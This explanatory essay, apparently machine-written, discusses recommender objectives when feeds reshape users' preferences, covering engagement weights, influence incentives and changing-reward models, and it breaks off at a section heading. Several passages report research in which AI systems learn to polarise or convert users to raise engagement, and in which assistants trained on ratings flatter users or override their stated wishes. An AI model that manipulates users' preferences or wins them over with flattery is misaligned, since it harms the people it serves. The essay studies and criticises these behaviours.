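# Choosing objectives for recommender systems that change what their users want

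## What a recommender optimises, and why preference change makes it hard to justify

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show a particular person from a collection far too large for anyone to look through. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as everyday examples. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adds music and film streaming, shopping and advertising, and notes that a recommender, unlike a search engine, can act without a query.

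Engineers train a recommender to maximise a quantity called its objective function. On most platforms this measures engagement, meaning user behaviour that a company can log, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. The usual defence of such an objective is that it gives users what they want. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call this the dominant narrative in the research literature and argue that it is defective, because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Even with such an account, the defence would face another difficulty. People look at a feed every day for years, and it may change what they want. If it does, their satisfaction with it is partly a product of the feed.

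The name "recommender system" makes it easy to miss that these systems change what their users want. Tapestry, a system that Xerox PARC presented in 1992, let people record their reactions to documents so that others could filter by them. In 1997, Paul Resnick and Hal Varian named such tools "recommender systems". 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026) argues that this label framed the technology as friendly advice, and that "preference shapers" would have drawn attention to its effect on users' preferences.

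### How a feed gets made

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides recommendation into stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then selects candidates with a quick calculation, because there can be billions of items. A more compute-intensive model scores each candidate by how worthwhile it would be to show it to this person now, and the platform orders the feed by these scores.

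X, formerly Twitter, has made its scoring step public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described the 2023 release as the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. In August 2026 the company released more code, including the parameters that weigh the signals, but withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports an estimate that the new codebase is 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one.

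The formula is simple. Write pₖ(u, i) for the predicted probability that user u will take action k on item i (like it, reply to it, report it), and wₖ for the weight on that action. Then:

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)

Machine learning estimates the probability that a user will take each action on a post, and people choose how to weight those probabilities, or at least choose the longer-run measure, such as retention, that they use to tune the weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August 2026 code, X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. The system scores a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50, and shows 35.

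Suppose a recommender is ranking two posts for one reader, using invented probabilities. She has a 20% chance of liking a calm explainer and a 1% chance of replying to it. She has a 4% chance of liking a provocation and a 5% chance of replying to it. If we count only likes and replies, and use X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the explainer scores 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15 and the provocation scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.27, so the provocation ranks first. If the reply weight is cut from 5 to 1, the scores become 0.11 and 0.07, and the explainer ranks first even though the reader and the predictions are the same.

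Some of the gap between weights corrects for differences in how often people take each action. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to have any effect, which is one reason given in the code for the size of the numbers. The weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, not the count of likes a post already has, so weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like do not mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Correcting for rarity does not determine how much replies should matter overall, so somebody at X had to decide that. For original posts between people who follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. An experiment may have shown that this keeps people coming back, but choosing that as the goal would still be a value judgement.

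How a designer weights users' actions matters because the same action can mean different things. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply because a post has made them angry, click to find out more, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) say a designer has to trade off how well an action indicates that the user values the content, how hard it is for producers to game, and how accurately it can be predicted. They designed weights for Facebook using data on roughly 70 million shared URLs, and the weights that were best for users in their model also reduced misinformation, which they had not targeted. So designers can choose better or worse weights given an idea of what users value, but they have to get that idea from somewhere else.

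The platform logs how people respond to their feeds. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) describes how every scroll, play or purchase updates the system's estimate of the person's preferences and re-ranks what comes next. Recent actions have a fast effect, because the system uses them as input when it picks the next batch of posts, and a slower one when engineers retrain the model on the accumulated logs. In both cases the data are biased, because a log holds responses only to items that some earlier version of the system selected. If someone was never shown a documentary, for example, the log has no evidence of how they would respond to one.

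The feedback loop also involves the user's preferences. Preferences shape behaviour, but Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) stress in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour often comes first and creates a new preference. The next round of data may therefore come from a user whose tastes have changed.

### What counts as a preference

A preference is a person's ranking of options at a given time. Evidence about this ranking comes from several sources, which often disagree.

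Recommenders rely mostly on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what someone chooses. But a choice has more than one possible explanation. A man who watches five episodes until two in the morning may prefer the series to sleep, or he may prefer sleep and have poor self-control. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observation alone cannot settle how rational an agent is and what the agent prefers, so a normative assumption is also needed.

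A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. People's answers are not always candid, and they depend on how the question is worded. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have also largely dropped ratings as an input because ratings predict behaviour less well. That is an odd reason to drop them if the aim is to serve users rather than to predict what they will do.

The gap between the two kinds can be large. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 randomly selected X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each user's "Following" and algorithmic "For You" feeds on the same values. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's stated values than if they matched them. However, the survey asked about broad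 values rather than particular posts, and someone who values humility may still, on reflection, want to read an argument with someone boastful. The study also measured the mismatch at only one time, so it isn't evidence that the feed changed anyone. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to rank by stated values instead, which asks users how they prioritise such values and feeds those priorities into the ranking model.

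A reflective preference is the ranking a person would arrive at with full information, enough time and no pressure. Many philosophers and economists think this is the preference that matters for a person's interests. Franklin and colleagues object that the choice of conditions already takes a side, since some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. Anyone who favours calm judgements over emotional ones is acting on a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. A familiar example is the guilty pleasure, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe as enjoying a film while wishing one didn't. Their scheme also includes the reverse, "guilty hatred", such as disliking opera while wishing one liked it.

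### Changes of belief, mood and habit

A viewing log can look the same whether or not a user's preferences have changed. Suppose a man starts watching poker streams every evening, and for more hours each week. He may have come to believe, wrongly, that he could make a living at poker, in which case he would stop if he saw the odds, because he was only after the money. He may be having a dull month, and go back to films when it passes. He may open the stream at nine out of habit, although he would choose a film if he stopped to think. Or he may know the odds, feel fine, have thought about it, and now rank poker above the films he used to love. His preference has changed only in this last case.

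Franklin and colleagues would draw the boundary much more widely. They count as preference any conscious or automatic process that brings about liking or disliking, and they include emotions and habits. For a research programme on how AI systems affect people that makes sense, since a feed that wrecks someone's evenings matters whatever one calls the mechanism. It is too wide for judging objectives, because the remedies differ. A false belief can be checked against the facts. A passing mood or a habit can be checked against the ranking the same person holds when rested and paying attention. When the ranking itself has moved, the thing one would have used for checking is the thing that changed. (In practice the cases run together, and a habit can harden into a taste.)

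Preferences also change without the influence of software. A change counts as induced only if it would not have happened without the system, so identifying one requires a baseline for how the person's preferences would have developed otherwise.

### Two feeds that both pass

This simplified example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the problem. A company can train its recommender on objective A, which yields feed A, or on objective B, which yields feed B. Whichever it picks, users' tastes adapt to the feed they get. After a year, users rate both feeds out of ten.

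| | Rating of feed A | Rating of feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who spent the year on feed A | 8 | 3 |
| Users who spent the year on feed B | 3 | 8 |

Whether the company picks A or B, its users end up preferring that choice by a wide margin, and the company can truthfully claim to give them what they want. Because each objective shapes the preferences used to judge it, the company can't use user satisfaction to choose between them.

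An experiment doesn't obviously help. Suppose the company runs feed A and moves a random sample of users to feed B for two weeks. Their ratings drop from 8 to about 3, and the engineers conclude that B is worse. A rival firm that runs feed B and moves a sample to A would conclude that B is better. Both firms' measurements are accurate. If the engineers waited a year instead, the sample's ratings would rise to 8 and the two feeds would tie.

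One could break the tie by altering the numbers. Say users of feed B end up rating it only 6. Feed A now produces more satisfaction, and a company might be tempted to stop there. But A may have won by leaving people with tastes that are easier to satisfy, and it is far from clear that this counts in its favour. (Under some objectives every best policy involves changing the user's preferences, a situation known as an influence incentive.)

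Another approach is to consult users' meta-preferences, their preferences about which tastes to have. Ashton and Franklin argue that this is the only way to tell a welcome shift from an unwelcome one, since a causal analysis can at most show that the recommender produced the shift. A woman who wanted to learn to like opera, and now does, seems to have no complaint. Meta-preferences are less helpful when the year on the feed has also changed which tastes people want to have, and users of feed A and feed B may be equally glad of their new tastes.

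Measuring how strongly real feeds change users' tastes requires field experiments. The argument holds even if the effects are smaller than those in the table, provided they are large enough to reverse the ranking of the objectives a company is choosing between.

### Explanation, goodness and the right to impose

People who argue about recommender objectives are often answering different questions. One is why a platform has the objective it does. Stray and colleagues note that subscription services need to keep their subscribers, shops optimise for revenue or profit, and every recommender has to be useful to its operator by some measure. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) observe that development teams and business units usually set the goals. Engagement is also easy to measure. These facts explain a platform's objective, but they don't give users a reason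 to welcome it.

Whether a company adopted an objective purely for money or from the best motives doesn't settle whether it is good for users. Finding fault with the present feed doesn't settle that either. *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content* criticises studies of how recommenders distort cultural consumption for giving no guidance on what appropriate curation would be.

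Whether an objective is good is a separate question from whether anyone has the right to impose it on others. Stray and colleagues give an example. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. Is the platform allowed, or even obliged, to override her stated intention to watch them? One can be sure that she would be better off without the videos and still doubt that a company has the standing to make that decision for her. Where the aim is social good, *Recommending With, Not For* argues that the goals should come from participatory, democratic processes accountable to the people affected. The worry is greater in two-feed cases, because whoever picks the objective also partly picks the tastes by which users will later judge it.

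The main proposals differ in which of these questions they address and how much they still rely on preferences. Defenders of preference satisfaction keep it as the standard and try to improve it with better evidence of what users want. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's rankings into one decision, ask how a single objective can serve users who disagree. Some political philosophers look for objectives that people could all agree to despite their different tastes and values. Others ask whether the earlier or later self's preferences should take priority when the two conflict. Some computer scientists would limit how far a system may move its users from a baseline. Proponents of a related view judge a change by how it came about, accepting learning but ruling out manipulation. Theorists of well-being, capabilities (what people are able to do and be) or public purpose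 measure an objective by goods that do not depend on what users currently prefer. Proceduralists would let users, citizens or regulators choose the objective, and would judge it by how they chose it.

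## How training can reward changing the user

In the two-feed example, users' tastes adapted to whichever feed the company picked, though no one was aiming for that. Training can also favour a feed because of how it changes users' tastes. Whether this happens depends on how the objective function adds up a user's responses over time.

The usual way to describe such sums is with a Markov decision process, which models a series of choices where each choice affects the situation at the next. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Reinforcement learning methods search, largely by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

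Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) explain in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that, for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, the action is an item or a batch of items, the state is mostly a record of the user's recent behaviour, and the reward is usually engagement. They add that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use such systems. X's scoring formula ranks a post by the responses it is likely to get now, whereas a reinforcement learner's objective also includes the post's effect on later responses.

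In this standard model there is only one reward function, so a given step gets the same score whoever the user has become. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their changing-reward model, which they call a Dynamic Reward MDP, has five parts:

- S, the states of the outside world
- Θ, the ways of scoring outcomes that the person might come to have, each written θ
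- A, the system's actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to state s′ and leaves the person with way of scoring θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ

An action can now change the person as well as the world. In this model, θ covers anything that affects how someone evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. A man who watches poker because he has the odds wrong and a man who has come to love poker would both count as changed. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods for estimating people's reward functions from their feedback can't reliably separate preferences from the other things θ covers. So a result about "influence" in this model is not always about preferences in the narrow sense.

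With several reward functions, there may be no single best policy, because a policy can be best by one θ and terrible by another. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every θ that the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which θ to use to score each step.

### Scores from whoever is present

Training on live engagement makes this decision by default. When a recommender shows an item at step t, the click comes from the user as she is at step t. Adding up the clicks therefore means adding up the scores of a series of selves, each judging only the step at which it was present:

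U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to step H

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective. The person living through each moment judges it, which sounds fair, but θ₁ depends on what the system did at the step before. A policy can therefore raise the total by showing the user things she likes better or by turning her into someone who gives higher scores, and both gains count equally in the sum.

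In the paper's main example, a system has two choices at each step. It can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Original Bob scores conspiracy content at −100 and its absence at 10. Converted Bob scores it at 100 and its absence at −100. If Bob starts in his original state and the system exposes him at every step, the first exposure scores −100 because original Bob judges it, and every later exposure scores 100 because converted Bob judges it.

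| Horizon | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it shows conspiracies at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, influencing Bob scores higher under the real-time objective than leaving him alone, so the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Original Bob objects to every step, including the later ones, and would score three steps of conspiracies at −300, while converted Bob would score them at +300. The objective scores them at 100 because it blends the two Bobs' preferences, so its score matches neither of theirs.

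A defender of the real-time objective might reply that if the scores are right, converting Bob is best, and that anyone who finds this absurd must think the scores are wrong. Perhaps original Bob should have scored the first exposure far below −100, since it would lead to many years as a conspiracy theorist. But if he may lower his score in proportion to the horizon, converted Bob may raise his in the same way, and the two can keep adjusting their scores against each other without end. Carroll and colleagues point out that the real-time objective needs two contested assumptions: that a person's good is a sum over moments, and that scores given by different selves are on the same scale.

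In another of their examples, the second assumption does more damage. A person in her ordinary state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her influenced state, she scores them at 25 and 20. She would therefore rather be left alone in either state. Over three steps, leaving her alone yields 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the real-time objective favours influencing her despite that preference. One could defend this if the higher scores meant that she was better off, but a platform would need a reason to believe that, and more clicks would be a weak reason.

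The structure of the scores doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to a story about Diana, who is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but who wants the nudges once she is energised. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on scores and transitions can treat them differently. Any reason to do so must come from outside the model, for example from facts about how the change came about.

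### Why a long horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy makes the person's reward function evolve differently than it would have if the system had always done nothing. This baseline is unclear for a feed, which has to show something. The definition doesn't require the system to intend the change. It also covers side effects, where the optimal policy changes people even though the change does nothing to increase the objective.

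Their theorem concerns a simplified class of cases. There are a finite number of states and two ways of scoring, before and after influence. Nothing happens by chance, some reachable action takes the person from "before" to "after", and there is no way back. Write r̄ for the average real-time score per step over an endless run, s₀ for the starting state and s′ for the state just after the influence. Suppose there is a policy π such that

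r̄(π, s′, θ_after) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_before) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person, and ε is a positive number. Then for any sufficiently long horizon, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive.

A long enough horizon makes influence optimal if the influenced person can be kept giving higher scores on average than the uninfluenced person ever would. Causing the change lowers the total score once, by C, while the benefit grows by about ε with every step. The net gain over H steps is therefore roughly εH − C, which is positive once H exceeds C/ε. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, who reverts when the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies. Converting him yields 90H − 200 more than doing nothing, which first becomes positive at H = 3.

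The condition is weak, and it can be met whether or not the change is welcome. A language app whose learners enjoy lessons more as they improve would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't imply that any actual training run will find the influential policy, since it describes the best policy and training often produces a worse one.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

If the incentive comes from counting scores at later steps, an obvious remedy is to ignore them. Under the myopic objective, the system picks whatever the user's current self scores highest at the current step. This protects Bob while he is in his original state, because a single exposure to conspiracy content scores −100. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep showing him conspiracy content.

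The myopic objective also does badly when influencing the user raises the immediate reward but lowers later ones. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a misleading clickbait headline gets a better immediate response than honest news, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and her scores fall from then on. A system with a horizon of one step recommends clickbait to a user who still trusts it, while a system with a longer horizon recommends the news because it counts the later losses. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded.

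But a longer horizon that removes clickbait may also allow strategies that take many steps, such as building up a compulsive habit. Carroll and colleagues raise this as a hypothetical. They also construct an example in which influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. The influenced person's enthusiasm starts high and falls by one point each step. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. With two to five steps it is possible but not optimal, with six to fifteen it is optimal, and from sixteen it is no longer optimal. An engineer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive to influence the person.

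It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose engineers train a model to predict how much longer a viewing session will last if they show a given video now, and the recommender always picks the video with the highest prediction. The system looks myopic because it chooses one video at a time, but the length of a session depends on everything the viewer watches afterwards, including the system's own later recommendations. If the engineers repeatedly deploy the system, collect new sessions and retrain the predictor on them, each round improves the policy against predictions that already take the previous policy into account. With accurate enough predictions, the process converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would have found.

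Carroll and colleagues prove this for an idealised version of the procedure and note that YouTube was maximising session watch time myopically in 2016. They say the effective horizon of such a system is the longest horizon among the metrics it predicts, which could be months for user retention. They add that real platforms filter and re-rank their feeds, that tastes and catalogues keep shifting, and that long-run predictions are often poor. It is unknown how much these factors weaken the effect.

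### What happened in simulations

Experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that myopia is hard to enforce. The paper distinguishes between incentives that are present and incentives that are revealed. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's measured performance, and it is revealed if the training method would teach the system that behaviour. Myopic training is supposed to keep incentives to change users hidden, so that the system doesn't learn to act on them.

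Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. A program trained only on the present step should always defect, so regular cooperation means that training is also rewarding effects on later steps. Ordinary learners passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed. Those that had cooperated in the previous round had an advantage when they were scored, so the selection step kept them. A company that runs several versions of a recommender and keeps the ones with the best figures may be doing something similar, even if each version is trained only on immediate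 results.

Some learners failed without any such selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. A learner that mostly repeats its previous action has usually cooperated just before it cooperates again. It therefore receives the benefit of the earlier cooperation and attributes that benefit to its current action.

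Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step, a user of some type arrives, the recommender chooses a topic for the top slot, and the user clicks on an article. Seeing a topic in the top slot raises that user type's interest in it, and users who like the top article become more likely to return. The recommender's performance is its accuracy in predicting clicks. Over 20 trials, adding population-based training with 20 learners made the recommender accurate sooner. Users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the user base had typically collapsed to a single type.

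The simulation's designers made its users changeable, so the finding is only that population-based training changed them more than ordinary training did, with the same measure of performance. This held only for recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and below that level population-based training changed users less. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

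A recommender can improve its metrics by changing people's tastes, or by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict. In the second case, a survey would still find the remaining users pleased, even if nobody's preferences had changed. Such a survey is poor evidence that the feed gives people what they want, because it excludes the users who left.

Kasirzadeh and Evans study full reinforcement learning, where the system is meant to plan ahead. They use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. A user's opinions can affect the reward even when the system has access only to clicks. In their example, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student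 politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Reading also affects opinions, so the graph contains a path from today's recommendation to tomorrow's opinions, and from there to later clicks and reward. Redesigning what the system records doesn't easily remove this path.

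They then simulated a recommender of political content, modelling the shifts in users' opinions on a known cause of opinion change on social media. A standard Q-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then match their polarised views, which made its later recommendations succeed more reliably. This is the strategy from Bob's case, but discovered in training instead of worked out on paper. As with the news site, the designers decided how easily users' opinions would shift, and the simulation was far smaller than a real platform. The result is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm will find such a strategy if one is available, but it doesn't establish how far one is available with real people. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open empirical question whether deployed reinforcement-learning recommenders learn to exert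 harmful long-term influence on users.

### Change without any planning

A recommender can change its users without an incentive of this sort, even if it assumes, as many do, that their tastes are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses one common design that makes this assumption, the contextual bandit. A contextual bandit treats each user's preferences as a fixed list of numbers, which it estimates from the user's responses. It divides its recommendations between exploiting (showing what currently looks best) and exploring (trying other things to improve the estimates). In the paper's model, however, users' preferences drift towards what the system recommends.

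In a made-up example, a listener likes jazz slightly more than folk, at 0.52 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each track she hears closes 1% of the gap between her liking for that genre and the maximum. If the system always plays the genre that looks best, her liking for jazz rises to 0.82 after 100 tracks, while folk stays at 0.48. If it alternates between the two, they end up at 0.71 and 0.69. Always playing jazz turns a near tie into a strong preference, which will then look in the system's records like evidence that it was right about her from the start.

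Lankireddy and colleagues approximate the average behaviour of the system and its users with differential equations to study where both settle in the long run. Under some conditions, the bandit learns what the population prefers despite its false assumption. But the balance between exploring and exploiting strongly affects what people end up preferring, and algorithms that exploit more can polarise them. Earlier models they review gave similar results. In one by Rossi and colleagues (2021), less randomness in news recommendations made the algorithm more effective but also polarised opinions more.

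These results are mathematical, and they assume that people's tastes move towards what they are shown. Someone who gets sick of jazz after 40 tracks would behave differently. If the assumption is roughly right, a recommender influences its users even when engineers leave users' changes out of the model. Nobody then chooses the direction of that influence, and a setting such as the rate of exploration, which engineers normally tune for efficiency, partly determines what people come to like.

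### Chat assistants

The same problem can arise when companies train chat assistants on human feedback. People compare or rate an assistant's answers, engineers fit a reward model to those judgements, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. A person rates an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have affected how she judges it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare this method to an objective that lets the later self score everything.

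The difference is large for Bob. Under the real-time objective, the original Bob scores the first exposure −100, which protects him from influence when the horizon is short. If he rates the exposure only after it has changed him, the same step scores 100, so the system is rewarded for influencing him even with a horizon of one.

Carroll and colleagues describe a less outlandish case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The company trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So when she asks for fast food, the assistant soothes her and orders it. She ends up content and her ratings are sincere, but this outcome might well have horrified her when she made the original request.

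They base this argument on how the training is structured and don't test it in an experiment. As supporting evidence, they cite sycophancy, the documented tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. They argue that, unless developers take special measures, training on ratings can favour any way of winning the rater over, including flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out inconvenient information.

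We would expect sycophancy if training rewarded assistants for changing users' preferences, but it is weak evidence that assistants do change them. Most people already enjoyed flattery before they used chatbots, and an assistant can exploit that preference without changing it.

Whether training rewards changing the user also depends on who rates the answers. If hired raters judge isolated answers, a shift in a user's preferences over months of conversation doesn't affect the reward, and training can favour shifting them only to the extent that the raters respond to the answers as she does. If the company trains on its own users' ratings across many conversations, the people the assistant changes also score it, as with a feed.

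## The case for giving users what they want

Defenders of preference satisfaction can accept that training may reward a system for changing its users and still hold that nobody is better placed to judge a feed than the person looking at it. This position comes from welfare economics, which ranks policies by how well off they leave people and usually measures that by how far people get what they prefer. Recommender designers mostly work within this tradition, even if they don't use its vocabulary. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, point out that the field's traditional task of finding the best items for a user is conceptually close to revealed preference. They argue that designers who also weigh the interests of suppliers, the platform and society follow the methods of neoclassical welfare economics. These interests can conflict.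 For example, a dating site may lose a customer if it finds her a perfect match.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* that researchers should take economics more seriously and make social welfare an explicit aim of machine learning. They say nobody has justified the assumption that more accurate predictions improve collective well-being.

### Why defer to users

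The simplest reason to give users what they want is that they know their own lives. A nurse coming off a night shift may want forty minutes of cake-decorating videos, and a reviewer grading her feed for educational value would mark it down without knowing about the shift. Her choices may also be better evidence of what she wants than what she says when asked. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) gives economists' usual argument for this, which is that people have to live with their choices and so have more reason to get them right than to answer a question accurately.

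Someone has to apply any other standard, and on a large platform that would probably be a company with its own interests. The same article discusses the view of the philosophers Haybron and Tiberius that a legitimate welfare policy must not impose an outside standard of well-being on people. They think policymakers should respect people's fairly robust values rather than every preference that shows up in behaviour. They don't claim that well-being consists in getting what one values, only that policymakers must act as if it did. This makes the defence harder to refute, because finding satisfied preferences that do people no good isn't enough to show that YouTube may overrule those preferences.

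Personalisation also seems to help. Few people would swap their YouTube homepage for a random draw from everything on the site. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured people's preferences, then gave them choices filtered by personalised recommendation algorithms. When the algorithm optimised only for the user's utility, people chose options with higher expected value. This is good evidence for giving users what they want when their preferences exist before the recommendations do.

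A chronological feed is a stronger baseline than random selection. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, mostly from large platforms, and on the public evidence for what they said. That evidence includes a 2020 experiment in which researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to roughly chronological feeds. Over the next three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. We would expect this if people liked the ranked feed better, but also if they found it harder to stop using.

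### Choosing what one doesn't want

Choice can be a poor guide to welfare even if nobody's preferences change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Meta document about a setting that hides like counts. When people had to turn it on, 0.72% did, but 35% left it on when it was the default. Someone who inferred preferences from these choices would conclude either that almost nobody wants like counts hidden or that about a third of users do, depending on the default.

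Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when a platform infers what its users want from what they consume. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. They assume that the platform, like the host, only wants to please, so the result doesn't depend on greed.

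In their model, two systems inside the user decide together. The impulsive system reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a session:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective system while it still wants more
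- W, the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time an item takes
- q, the probability after each item that the reflective system still wants more
- p, the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system, which they call its "moreishness"

The reflective system wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive system keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. So if she opens the app at all:

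expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She can foresee this and stays away if her expected utility would be negative. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform steadily makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Expected items per session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

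The platform can see the middle column but not the last one, so its engineers would record one success after another until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where the user's utility reaches zero, which here is at 15 items.

Longer sessions can also come with higher utility, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether a change helped the user. Starting from the top row, raising q to 0.9 would double the session to 10 items and double her utility to 20. Raising p to 5/6 instead would also give 10 items but halve her utility to 5.

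Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Moreishness can even help, up to a point, if gripping items are also more enjoyable on reflection. But engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

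The model gives priority to the reflective system's preferences, which is the kind of value judgement that Franklin and colleagues question. But past sessions do not change the user's tastes in the model, so this objection to engagement would hold even if no feed had ever changed what anyone wanted.

### Can users train their own feeds?

A defender might reply that users can teach the recommender what they want by ignoring what they don't. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much this demands of them. In this model, the user's reflective system decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and her impulsive system decides for how long. The algorithm infers what kind of user she is from what she accepts and refuses, then maximises engagement.

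One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer's music keeps her listening for 10 tracks on average and calm music for 4. If she always accepts both, the algorithm gets more listening by playing the singer. For calm music to get more, she has to accept the singer less than 4/10 of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

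The sacrifice is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm if they plan beyond a critical horizon, and otherwise end up serving its objective. The horizon can be long, and it depends partly on other people, because the algorithm's initial estimate about her comes from users in general. A signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click that brings no direct benefit, can shorten the horizon considerably, because it lets her express strong disinterest without refusing so much.

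Few people use such buttons. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users use ranking controls, apart from following accounts. Still, these few people's clicks can help everyone if engineers use them to train a predictor. At Facebook, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But adding light negative feedback, such as clicking the X on a post, to a model that predicts dislikes raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3%.

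### Asking users instead

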